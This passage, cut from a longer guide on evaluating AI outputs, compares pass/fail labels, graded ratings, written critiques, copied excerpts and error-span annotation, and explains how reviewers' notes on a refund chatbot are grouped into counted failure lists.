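Training is a second complication. Before starting the yes/no tasks, annotators practised on three conversations, saw explanations of their mistakes and had to do well on the last one. Finch and colleagues describe no such training for the ratings. The researchers had also revised the yes/no tasks over several pilots. In the first, annotators had to keep up to nine labels in mind, and alpha was 0.18. In the second, with at most four labels per task, it was 0.49. Part of that rise came from using more experienced annotators,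 but among graduate-level annotators alone, alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. This suggests that the layout of the task can greatly affect agreement even when annotators still have only two options.

The methods also took very different amounts of time:

| Method | Median minutes per conversation |
|---|---|
| All 16 yes/no labels, every message | 25.6 |
| Final, smaller set of yes/no labels, every message | 15.2 |
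| Eight 1-to-5 ratings, every message | 19.9 |
| Eight 1-to-5 ratings, whole conversation | 2.8 |

Applying the final set of yes/no labels took less time than rating every message, but more than five times as long as rating whole conversations. Finch and colleagues conclude that whole-conversation ratings may still be the most efficient way to measure overall quality, and recommend adding the yes/no labels to find a chatbot's strengths and weaknesses.

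Low agreement on single conversations also matters less when the goal is to compare chatbots. In the 2023 study, students, paid annotators and chatbot developers rated the same material, and their scores for individual conversations agreed poorly. The developers saw larger differences between the chatbots, but the other groups' estimates of the gap between two chatbots seldom differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* reports a similar pattern. Its three raters' alphas fell below 0.667, a common minimum for tentative conclusions, yet on the English answers each rater ranked the three models in the same order for empathy, comprehensiveness and personalisation.

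Newer comparisons haven't isolated the effect of the number of options either. In the Google study of health answers described earlier, the questions also became more precise. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the criteria the same and compared two grades with three, adding a grade for partial success. It measured how well automated judges matched people, using macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives each grade equal weight. Macro F1 was about 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Random guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common grades and 0.33 with three, so much of the gap could again come from having fewer categories.

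Reviewers can be very consistent with both pass/fail labels and graded scores when the task is narrow enough. *Evaluating a Guideline-Integrated Clinical Interaction Framework Vs a Standard Large Language Model* tested dietary advice for people with recurrent kidney stones. Reviewers agreed on 99.4% of yes/no safety judgments, with a kappa of 0.94. The averages of three reviewers' graded scores had reliabilities of 0.96 to 0.99, which would correspond to roughly 0.89 to 0.97 for a single reviewer's scores.

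### Checklists and overall ratings in medical examinations

Medical schools have compared these formats for much longer. In a practical examination, an examiner watches a candidate perform a task such as suturing. *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015) describes the two usual ways of scoring it. The examiner either ticks off yes/no items on a checklist or rates broader aspects of the performance on global rating scales.

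In simulated clinical tasks, examiners agree only slightly more when they use checklists than when they give global ratings, even though each checklist item is specific. Pooled over more than 20 studies for each format, reliability between examiners is about 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Global ratings are somewhat more consistent from one examination task to the next, with a reliability of 0.80 compared with 0.69 for checklists.

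Individual studies differ widely on how reliable checklists are. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* followed 144 trainee doctors and calls the checklist the weakest link in the assessment because of its poor reliability. The checklist scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with the examiners' overall rating, compared with 0.85 for a nine-item competency scale. By contrast, a *comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating* in simulated emergencies involving children found reliabilities above 0.9 for both instruments. It credits careful design and rater training, and its rating scale had descriptions attached to its points.

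This evidence weakens the idea that splitting a judgment into yes/no items is enough to make reviewers agree, but it doesn't transfer perfectly to AI outputs. An examiner can miss a step while writing down the previous one, whereas someone reviewing a refund reply can reread it. Reviewers can also look up the answers to many checks on AI outputs. They can't do that for tone or helpfulness, and the evidence gives little reason to expect that switching from five options to two will make them much more consistent on those.

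### Agreeing on the wrong answer

High agreement doesn't guarantee correct verdicts. If neither reviewer opens the policy page, both may pass the headphones reply because it is friendly and 30 days sounds normal. Two reviewers who fail every reply longer than 200 words and pass the rest would have a kappa of 1, although they would be measuring length. If both pass everything, raw agreement is 100% but kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

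Where teams already know the correct verdict on some outputs, they can mix those in to catch some of this. Khashabi and colleagues did so when they used their service to evaluate German-to-English translations. About 5% of the items were correct reference translations, and another 5% were good translations of a different text, which looked right at a glance. With these items they identified and removed 5 of 88 annotators. The shop could similarly add a few replies with a wrong deadline.

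Pushing for more agreement can also make the data worse. If the shop tells reviewers to pass any reply that contains the word "sorry", they will agree more often about empathy, but their labels will be a less accurate measure of it.

### Outputs with more than one right label

Sometimes a single reviewer finds more than one label reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, a later version of the study of forced choices described earlier. Indeterminacy can arise when the reviewer lacks context or when the instructions define a word like "toxic" too loosely.

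When a question has more than one reasonable answer, reviewers can disagree even if they see the output in exactly the same way. Suppose two reviewers both think "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers to whether a cheerful tone suits a complaining customer. If each independently clicks "yes" three times out of four, they will give different answers $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25$ of the time, or 37.5%. Kappa would count those as disagreements, and more training wouldn't remove them unless reviewers were taught which answer to choose.

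Where a "maybe" option isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting reviewers mark every label they consider reasonable. This separates the two replies from the earlier example that both got 70% yes under a forced choice, because the 40 people in 100 who could accept either answer to the ambiguous one now count on both sides:

| Reply | "Yes" is acceptable | "No" is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
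| Ambiguous tone | 80% | 60% |
| Divided readers | 70% | 30% |

The shop can then decide how to treat doubtful cases. If it holds back any reply whose tone at least half of reviewers could reasonably reject, it would hold back the first reply and send the second. The method also works for graded scores, since a reviewer can mark both 3 and 4.

The published version extends the earlier test of automated judges from toxicity to 11 rating tasks. Using nine language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual way of choosing a judge could pick one that performed up to 31% worse than the one their new method picked. The models differed a lot in how they chose a label when more than one seemed acceptable. Whether a model chose the same label as people therefore didn't reliably show whether it treated the same labels as acceptable.

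However, the 31% comes from a simulation. The researchers had only forced-choice labels from human reviewers, so they varied the assumed chance that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The result shows how large the problem can get under plausible assumptions, but they didn't measure what happens when reviewers can mark every acceptable label.

Marking several labels may also take reviewers more effort. A team that already has forced-choice labels doesn't need to redo them all. In the simulations, collecting both a forced choice and all acceptable labels for 100 outputs, and using them to estimate how reviewers settle doubtful cases, worked almost as well as collecting all acceptable labels for every output.

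## Written comments: from notes to a list of failures

Unlike a label or a score, a comment can record a failure that nobody thought to ask about, such as a return link that goes to an error page. But someone has to sort the comments into a list of failures before the shop can count them, and the list depends a good deal on who does the sorting.

### From notes to counts

AI teams have borrowed a procedure that social scientists developed for interview transcripts and similar material. The version Husain and Shankar recommend in *AI Evals* has roughly five steps:

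1. Choose varied outputs, for example a random sample plus some unusually long conversations and some that customers complained about.
2. Read each output and write down what went wrong from the user's side. Social scientists call this open coding. A code is a short description attached to a piece of text, and the coding is "open" because there is no fixed list to choose from.
3. Group similar notes and name each group. This is axial coding, and for a product team the named groups are the failure list.
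4. Count the notes in each group.
5. Keep reading until new outputs stop adding failures or changing the definitions of old ones. Social scientists call this point theoretical saturation.

Every way of choosing outputs misses some failures. A small random sample can easily contain no rare failures, and complaints leave out problems that customers don't report. If a model picks out suspicious conversations, the selection favours the kinds of failure the model can already detect. Husain and Shankar therefore keep some random outputs in every batch.

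The notes should include faults that have nothing to do with the language model, because reviewers leave the cause for later. In one example, a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link. That belongs in the notes even if the agent has no way to fetch a link, because the customer still doesn't have one.

### Ten notes on the refund assistant

Suppose a reviewer reads 40 of the shop's refund conversations and writes notes on ten of them:

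1. "Says 30 days, policy is 14."
2. "Customer asks who pays the postage. No answer."
3. "Tells customer a sale item can go back. It can't."
4. "Return link goes to an error page."
5. "Parcel arrived smashed and the reply opens with 'Great news!'"
6. "Made-up return window."
7. "Asks for the order number again. Customer gave it two messages ago."
8. "Customer asks for a human twice, gets the return form twice."
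9. "She'd thrown the box away and wanted to know if that mattered. Never addressed."
10. "Confusing."

Nobody can file note 10 without reopening the conversation. It turns out that the reply gives the deadline as 14 days in one paragraph and 30 in another. Five more words from the reviewer would have saved the second reading. With that settled, the notes yield this failure list:

| Failure | Notes | Count |
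|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund deadline | 1, 6, 10 | 3 |
| Customer's question left unanswered | 2, 9 | 2 |
| Wrong rule about which items qualify | 3 | 1 |
| Broken return link | 4 | 1 |
| Cheerful tone with an upset customer | 5 | 1 |
| Asks for details the customer already gave | 7 | 1 |
| No route to a human | 8 | 1 |

The five fact checks from earlier (deadline, return form, condition of the item, postage and refund date) would have caught the wrong deadlines and the missing answer about postage, but not the sale item, the cheerful opening, the repeated request or the customer who wanted a human. They would probably also have missed the broken link, since a reviewer checking that the reply says where to find the form might not click the link.

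A colleague could sort the same ten notes differently. Notes 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9 describe an assistant that doesn't listen, notes 1, 3, 6 and 10 describe wrong policy, and the broken link is in a group of its own. Listening is then the biggest problem, with five notes, whereas the deadline topped the first list. Both groupings are defensible, but they would lead engineers to work on different problems.

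One way to choose between them is to ask whether a single yes/no question could cover every note in a group. "Does every deadline in the reply match the policy?" covers notes 1, 6 and 10. "Does the assistant listen?" is as broad as "Is this a good reply?", so its group probably needs splitting.

Some notes also need splitting before anyone groups them. *AutoLibra* (2025), a method for turning people's feedback on AI agents into measurements, breaks each comment into aspects, each made up of something the agent did, what the person thought of it, and whether that opinion was positive or negative. One person praised an agent for a consistent travel itinerary but added that it froze in the last few minutes, which gives one positive aspect and one negative aspect. Someone sorting whole comments might have filed this one under praise and missed that the agent froze.

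### How many outputs to read

Whether a failure gets onto the list depends on how common it is and how reliably the reviewer notices it. If a share $p$ of outputs contain the failure and the reviewer notes it in a share $d$ of those, the chance of at least one note in $n$ independent outputs is

$$1 - (1 - pd)^n.$$

| Share of outputs with the failure | 30 outputs, always noted | 100 outputs, always noted | 100 outputs, noted 60% of the time |
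|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 3% | 60% | 95% | 84% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 45% |

A hundred outputs are enough to find most of the common problems, but a failure that affects one customer in a hundred has more than a one-in-three chance of being missed. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 outputs if the reviewer notes the failure every time it appears, and about 500 if the reviewer notes it 60% of the time.

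The shop can estimate $d$ by having a second person read some of the same outputs. If the second reviewer notes the wrong deadline in ten conversations and the first noted it in six of those ten, the first reviewer's rate is about 60%. The estimate will be too high if both reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle cases.

The chance of finding a failure also depends on why reviewers miss things. The table assumes that lapses are random, so a reviewer who overlooks a failure once may well catch it next time. Suppose instead that six reviewers in ten always notice a certain failure and the other four never do, perhaps because a curt tone doesn't bother them. One reviewer reading 100 outputs then has a 57% chance of recording a failure that occurs in 3% of them, and reading more outputs can't raise that above 60%. Two reviewers reading 50 different outputs each would together have a 72% chance.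 Splitting the work therefore helps if reviewers consistently miss the same kinds of failure, and doesn't reduce the chance of finding them if lapses are random. This is a reason to have a second reader even in teams where one expert sets the standard.

Saturation is hard to recognise. If 20 outputs in a row add nothing to the list, the team can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of outputs contain a new failure the reviewer would note. After 100 such outputs in a row, that figure falls to 3%.

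The grouping also affects the answer. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, puts the chance that the next note describes a new failure at roughly the share of notes whose failure has appeared only once. In the seven-item list above, that share is five notes out of ten, so the reviewer has plenty left to find. In the colleague's three groups, it is one out of ten, and the same reading looks nearly finished. Ten notes are far too few for a precise estimate, but broad groups reliably lower it because almost any new complaint fits into one of them.

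### Criteria that change during the review

Reviewers also change their minds about what counts as a failure. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this from a test of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks. The study recruited nine practitioners through Twitter who had built products on language models. They evaluated a model that extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described each name in a sentence. Participants chose criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and talked through their thinking for up to 40 minutes.

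Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require it only of most names. Another participant couldn't decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift. They argue that nobody can settle the criteria completely before judging outputs, because judging is partly how people work out what they want.

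Open coding is meant to let reviewers add criteria, but it is more worrying when they loosen one. The participants who gave up on "every name" may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have got used to what the model produced. Customers have to pay for postage, but if most of the shop's replies leave out the cost, a reviewer may stop thinking of that as a fault by the fiftieth reply.

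The study is small and has no comparison group. Its participants marked outputs good or bad instead of commenting on each one. Shreya Shankar also co-wrote *AI Evals*, so that guide's warnings about criteria drift aren't independent confirmation.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) separated the stages more cleanly in a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They interviewed five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs. Each person wrote criteria after reading only the request to the AI, then revised them after reading three answers. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 4.2. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling only after an answer had recommended them.

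This supports the idea that outputs prompt new criteria, but the numbers probably overstate what people would do unprompted, because the researchers had asked participants to refine or add to their lists. The new criteria also tended to resemble the outputs. For instance, a dietitian asked for bulleted lists after seeing neatly formatted answers. Szymanski and colleagues discuss whether such changes are drift or overfitting, in which people adapt their standards to the particular answers in front of them.

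However, people's priorities among criteria they already know seem fairly stable. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their overall scores were only moderately consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, but the importance they gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria held steady. Everyone rated the same eight qualities both times and couldn't add others, so the study doesn't show how often new outputs reveal a criterion people had never considered.

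If the shop's reviewer adds "no route to a human" to the list at the sixtieth conversation, they will have read the first 59 without looking for that failure. Once the list stops changing, the reviewer should reread those conversations or leave them out of any count.

### Why comment counts aren't failure rates

Counts of comments measure only how often reviewers mention a failure, because a reviewer may leave the comment box empty even when an output has faults. Suppose 10 of 100 replies give a wrong deadline and 20 are curt. If a reviewer notes nine of the wrong deadlines and six of the curt replies, wrong deadlines will look like the more common problem, although curt replies are twice as common.

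Other parts of the procedure distort the counts too. Husain and Shankar suggest that beginners note only the first failure in a conversation, because an early error often causes later ones. This saves effort but undercounts failures that tend to come late. If a wrong deadline near the start and a missing refund date at the end each occur independently in 20% of conversations, the notes will record the wrong deadline in 20% of conversations but the missing refund date in only 16%. Including extra complaints in the batch also makes the problems customers complain about look more common than they are.

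Even with a perfect reviewer and a random sample, a list of failures tends to overstate how often the rare ones occur, because it includes only failures that appeared in the sample. A failure that occurs in 1% of outputs has a 63% chance of appearing in 100 reviews, and when it does appear, it appears 1.6 times on average. Its rate estimated from the list would therefore average about 1.6% instead of 1%.

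Differences between reviewers add to this. Someone who writes easily may leave three notes where a colleague leaves one, and someone working in a second language may mention only faults that are easy to name. Language can also affect the sorting stage. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 students sort sentences from English TED talks by the kind of evaluation they expressed, such as emotion or moral judgment. Agreement was low despite a semester of training, and the researchers suspect that working in a foreign language contributed.

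To measure how common a failure is, the shop turns it into a pass/fail check and has a reviewer apply it to every output in a fresh random sample. The reviewer then has to look for the failure in each reply, so a blank comment box is no longer taken to mean that the reply is free of it. If 12 of 200 new replies fail the deadline check, the failure rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%.

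Some checks apply to only some of the outputs. "No route to a human" matters only when a customer has asked for one. If 20 of 200 customers ask and 8 don't get through, the failure affects 4% of all conversations and 40% of those where the customer asked. The shop would want both figures, to know how many customers are affected and how often the handover fails.

If a failure is too rare to turn up in a random sample, the team can search for likely cases, such as conversations with many retries. These examples help refine the definition of the failure, but the team can't use them to estimate how often it occurs.

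### Letting a model group the notes

Language models can now do much of the sorting, and in late 2026 Husain and Shankar recommended letting them, but only after a person has annotated at least 30 outputs by hand, because seeing an agent's early guesses can bias the reviewer's judgment. The agent can then propose groups and search the remaining outputs for similar failures, while a person accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain and Shankar suggested a pool of about 100 varied outputs, or more if new ones are still changing the list.

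These numbers come from experience, and the odds of finding a failure only partly support them. A reviewer who reads thirty outputs will almost certainly see a failure that affects 10% of conversations, but has only a 60% chance of seeing one that affects 3%. An agent that searches for more cases like the ones already in the notes won't reliably find the failures the reviewer missed, so the reviewer still needs to read some outputs that the agent didn't pick.

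Groups made by a model need checking because they can look tidy but hide important differences. Husain and Shankar give the example of a model that groups "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login issues, although the first is a stability problem and the second is a speed problem.

Most research on the question tests whether models can apply an existing list, which is easier than building one. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) used a model to code 17,407 chatbot messages with definitions that the researchers had fixed beforehand. One person checked a tenth of the results, and kappa between that person and the model ranged from 0.71 to 0.89. If the person could see the model's codes while checking, the true agreement may be lower.

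Agreement with people may also be the wrong test. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five models apply 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes two coders both assigned by the number that at least one of them assigned. If one coder tags a reply "wrong deadline" and "cheerful tone" and another tags it only "wrong deadline", the index is 0.5. The index averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, which would normally count as a poor result for the models.

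An education researcher then compared pairs of code sets without knowing where they came from. The researcher had a preference in 515 human–model pairs and chose the human's codes in 51.5% of them, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Which model did the coding mattered more than whether a person or a model did it. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the human coders in 59% of its comparisons, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 beat them in 37%.

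The results varied even more from code to code. When only one side had applied the code for deep, inquiry-based questions, the expert backed the models 65% of the time and the people 23%. For the code about adapting a task to students' different levels, the expert backed the people 86% of the time and the models 27%. These percentages are rough, because there was only one expert and typically about 18 disputed cases per code, but they suggest that the shop should decide separately for each type of failure whether to let a model do the sorting. A model may be good at sorting comments about wrong deadlines but poor at recognising a tone that doesn't suit the customer.

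When a model's sorting disagrees with the expert's, a vague category may be the cause. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving the same instructions to two more people who did not help set the reference answers. If they make the same kind of error, some of the model's errors probably come from the task. The paper's formula divides the model's errors in proportion to the two error rates. If people's error rate is 20% and the model's is 30%, the formula attributes 12 percentage points of the model's rate to the task and 18 to the model itself. The split is only approximate, since the formula would attribute half of the model's errors to the model itself even if people erred as often as the model. Xu and colleagues designed the method for ordered categories, but testing the instructions on two more people would be just as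 useful for a failure list.

People have made their clearest contribution in building the list. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the project that produced the 72 codes for teachers' messages. Models proposed labels for more than 21,000 short exchanges, and researchers merged and pruned them into 67 codes. When three people then applied the codes to new messages by hand, they found five kinds of request that the list didn't cover, including classroom management and school district finance. The comparison between people and models is imperfect because the new messages came from a later period, when teachers may have been asking for different things, and because the models were old (Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku).

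A newer system builds failure lists without human notes. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, in which models read the records of an agent's runs, propose named failures, and merge the duplicates. Four model annotators then apply the draft list to new runs, and the system revises it until the annotators agree well enough. The researchers point out that agreement shows the list is consistent but not that it is correct, so they also tested it on agent runs that experts had already labelled. Labels based on AdaMAST's list matched the experts' broad failure areas with a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for a list that people had written specifically for that dataset.

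The lists also helped to repair the agents. A coding agent solved 70% of its test problems when it checked its work against its own failure list, and 60% when it wrote free-form reflections on its mistakes. This is some evidence that sorting comments into named failures makes them more useful to whoever acts on them. The agent solved almost as many problems, 68%, with a general list of 14 failures written in advance for any system of cooperating agents.

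Even so, a general list can't include everything a particular product gets wrong. Cemri and colleagues built lists for six domains and found an average Jaccard index of 0.14 between them. The shop could start from another company's failure list, but it would still have to read its own refund conversations to learn that customers throw the box away.

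## Asking for a verdict and a reason in the same review

A list of failures shows what goes wrong but not whether a particular reply should reach a customer, and a pass/fail label records that decision without the reason for it. The reviewer has to read the reply either way, so a team can collect the verdict and the reason in one review. The reason may be a written critique, an excerpt copied from the reply or a set of marked errors, some of which take longer to record than others.

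### A pass/fail label with a written critique

In a 2024 guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* on hamel.dev, Husain describes a procedure for product teams:

1. The team picks one domain expert whose judgment sets the standard. For the shop, that could be the head of customer service.
2. It gathers varied conversations, using real customer messages or ones that a language model has written. They should cover different tasks, complications (such as an order number that doesn't exist) and types of customer.
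3. The expert answers one yes/no question about each conversation, "Did the AI achieve the desired outcome?", and writes a critique explaining the answer. The policy, the order details and anything else the expert needs should be on the same screen.
4. The team fixes any obvious faults, and the expert reviews new outputs.
5. The team writes instructions for an automated judge, with some of the critiques as worked examples, and revises them until the judge's verdicts match the expert's closely enough.

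The critique has to be detailed enough for a new employee to understand, and Husain names terseness as a common mistake. "Says 30 days, policy is 14" tells an engineer what to fix in the headphones reply. It doesn't tell a new employee whether a wrong deadline is enough to fail an otherwise good reply. A fuller critique might read:

> Fail. The reply gives the customer 30 days to return the headphones, but the policy allows 14. A customer who relies on that could miss the deadline and lose the refund. The directions to the return form are right and the tone is friendly, but they don't make up for a wrong deadline. With the correct deadline, this reply would pass.

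Replies that pass need critiques too, because these critiques show which faults the expert will tolerate. Suppose another reply gives the right deadline and form but doesn't mention postage. The expert could write: "Pass. The customer didn't ask about postage, so leaving it out isn't enough to fail the reply, but we should add it." An automated judge given both critiques has an example on each side of the threshold.

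Husain's own examples show how hard it is to make the threshold clear. An assistant that cancels a flight without asking for confirmation passes, while one that asks for a customer's billing details without a secure identity check fails. Both critiques call the fault a "critical oversight", so a new employee couldn't learn from them what rule separates a pass from a fail. The headphones critique is clearer because it ends with the change that would have turned the fail into a pass.

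The procedure comes from Husain's work with more than 30 companies, not from an experiment, and the guide doesn't report how long the critiques take to write. Husain also thinks the automated judge matters less than the reading people do to build it. *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results* (Willison, 2024) quotes him calling the building of a judge a "hack" to "trick people into carefully looking at their data".

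### A rating with a copied excerpt

A reviewer can avoid most of the writing by copying the passage they based the verdict on. For the headphones reply, that would be the sentence with the 30-day deadline.

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues tested this approach on search results in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016). They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker read a description of what someone was searching for and rated a web page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In one version of the task, workers gave only the rating. In another, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. In the third, one worker gave a rating with an excerpt and others reviewed it.

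The researchers collected five judgments per page for 700 pages in each version, 10,500 in all, and compared them with those of trusted assessors. The table reflects only whether workers judged a page relevant.

| | Rating only | Rating with excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of five | 84% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
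| Average time, practised workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

(Fleiss' kappa is a chance-corrected measure for more than two reviewers.)

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated these figures, so the gain came from asking for excerpts and not from using them. Differences in workers' experience don't explain the gain either. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on the same experiment, separates workers who had completed at least 20 tasks from the rest, using only the part of the data that had survived. With excerpts, accuracy was 78.5% instead of 63% for the experienced workers and 74.7% instead of 61.5% for the others.

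The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Five independent workers who are each right 65% of the time would normally produce a correct majority about 76% of the time, but the reported figure is 84%. A kappa of 0.61 makes this gap harder to explain, because people who agree that much tend to make the same mistakes, so voting corrects fewer of them. The gain of 8 percentage points for five workers may therefore be more reliable than the gain of 15 for one.

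Practised workers, who had done at least 20 tasks, made up only 8% of the workforce but did about half the judging. They were much slower on their first few tasks, and took longer to speed up when they had to copy excerpts. Both versions paid five cents, so people who found copying slow may have left before reaching 20 tasks. However, the times converged in the same way in a pilot that paid twice as much for ratings with excerpts, so these departures probably aren't the whole explanation.

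When workers have had practice, three ratings with excerpts take less time than five without, and the majority is right more often. The three ratings take about 87 seconds in total, compared with 135 seconds for the five, and their majority is right nearly 90% of the time.

### Why copying costs less than writing

A worker who rates a page carefully has to find the passage that makes it relevant, and can then copy that passage instead of composing a comment. Excerpts are also easier to check, because a program can confirm that the words appear on the page. Kutlu and colleagues recount that an earlier researcher who required free-text feedback received a lot of unhelpful text that was hard to filter out. They also describe an experiment by Drapeau and others in which written justifications generally improved accuracy, but spending the same money on more labels improved it more.

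Highlighting isn't always quick, though. When Zaidan and others introduced the technique in 2007, it doubled the time people needed to label film reviews. Their instructions asked for enough highlighted phrases to make a convincing case, which usually meant several per review, while the later workers needed only one short excerpt.

Writing a reason can be quick. In the two-stage version, reviewers saw the first worker's rating and excerpt, confirmed or changed the rating, and explained their decision in their own words. They took an average of 26 seconds, about the same as rating a page from scratch without giving a reason. Finding the evidence may take longer than writing about it, at least when the comment is short.

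Those reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. One worker rated a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt but copied a passage about dogs that needed a new home. The reviewer noticed the contradiction and reversed the rating. With only the rating, the reviewer would have had to read the page to find the mistake.

Excerpts work poorly as reasons when information is missing, because a quotation can show that a page contains something useful but not that the rest of the page contains nothing useful. Some workers who rated pages as irrelevant entered "N/A" instead of an excerpt. The shop's reviewers would have the same problem with a reply that never mentions postage, so they would need a way to mark a fact as missing.

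It's also unclear how well the results carry over to other tasks. Kutlu and colleagues report several differences in a follow-up study. In the original experiment, discarding ratings whose excerpts didn't resemble anyone else's raised the accuracy of five-worker votes from 92% to 96%, but the same kind of filtering lowered accuracy in the follow-up.

### Inferring the reasons behind old ratings

Many teams have old scores with no reasons attached. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate the missing reasons. They gave a model each item with the original rating instructions, and it reasoned step by step before giving a score. They repeated this 16 times for each item and kept the first attempt whose score matched the human one.

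The researchers tested the results on eight kinds of rating, including the complexity of short stories and the correctness of chatbot replies, and measured agreement with people by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Training a small model on the scores and the inferred reasoning raised its average tau from 0.20 to 0.28, while training it on scores alone gave 0.19. They also had a model turn recurring reasons into clearer rating instructions, which raised the average tau of four large commercial models from 0.32 to 0.36.

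These gains don't show that the inferred reasons were the reviewers' real ones. On a five-point scale, a model that picked scores at random would have about a 97% chance of matching the human score at least once in 16 attempts. If the shop's reviewer gave the headphones reply a 3 because of the deadline, a model could reach the same score by criticizing the layout. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a matching score makes the reasoning more likely to resemble the reviewer's but doesn't guarantee it.

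The shop could still use inferred reasons to improve an automated judge, because it can test the judge against new human scores. But it shouldn't add those reasons to its failure list, since they may not be complaints anyone had.

### Marking errors before giving a score

Researchers in machine translation have compared the costs of different ways to collect reasons more closely than most. They use three main methods:

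- In Direct Assessment, the reviewer gives a translation a score from 0 to 100 and doesn't mark any errors.
- In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained specialist marks each error and records its severity and type, such as terminology or style. A formula then turns the marks into a score, usually by deducting 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one.
- In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the reviewer marks each error as major or minor without naming its type, then gives the whole passage a score from 0 to 100.

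A reviewer using ESA on the headphones reply would highlight "30 days" as a major error and then choose a score. ESA also has a tag for missing content, so the reviewer could record that a reply left out the postage.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, compared the methods on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human translator. They ran new evaluations with ESA and MQM:

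| | MQM | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per passage, all reviewers pooled | 38 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Median time per passage, averaged across reviewers | 49 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Correlation between two groups' scores | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between the same reviewers' scores two months apart | 0.19 | 0.40 |

The MQM specialists also earned twice the hourly wage. Based on times averaged across reviewers, evaluating a passage therefore cost nearly three times as much with MQM as with ESA.

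The study doesn't report how long Direct Assessment took, because the Direct Assessment scores came from an earlier evaluation that didn't supply times. So it shows how much time reviewers save when they don't have to classify errors, but not how much longer a review takes when they mark errors as well as give a score.

The reliability figures are less clear than the cost figures. The two MQM groups used different software, and one marked more than six times as many errors per passage as the other, so their low correlation partly reflects differences in how the evaluations were run. Measuring each reviewer's agreement with themselves avoids this problem, but which method looks more reliable depends on the statistic. The ordinary correlations in the table are higher for ESA, while a version of Kendall's tau is higher for MQM (0.21, against 0.15 for ESA).

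ESA ranked the systems as well as MQM did, even though the standard was an independent, high-quality MQM evaluation, which should have favoured MQM. The new ESA and MQM evaluations each put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as the standard, and Direct Assessment did worse. On individual passages, Direct Assessment was only slightly behind ESA. Its correlation with the standard was 0.21, compared with 0.23 and 0.25 for two runs of ESA.

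The final score was worth collecting. When the researchers ignored it and applied the MQM formula to the ESA marks, the correlations with the standard fell to 0.17 and 0.24. One weakness of the formula is that it penalises length. A passage with two major errors loses 10 points, and a passage twice as long with the same error rate loses 20.

Reviewers' scores also reflected faults they hadn't marked. As an attention check, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA reviewers gave the damaged version a lower score than the original in 86% of cases, but they marked the random words in only 56%. A team therefore can't assume the marked errors fully explain a score, just as the legal rubrics described earlier missed some of what lawyers noticed when comparing drafts.

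### When a model marks the errors first

Reviewers spend much of their time looking for errors, so a model could do the first search. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested this with a tool based on GPT-4. The tool marked possible errors, and professional translators removed, changed or added marks before giving a score. The researchers wanted the tool to mark too much rather than too little, because removing a false alarm is quicker than finding a missed error.

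| | ESA | ESA with a model's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
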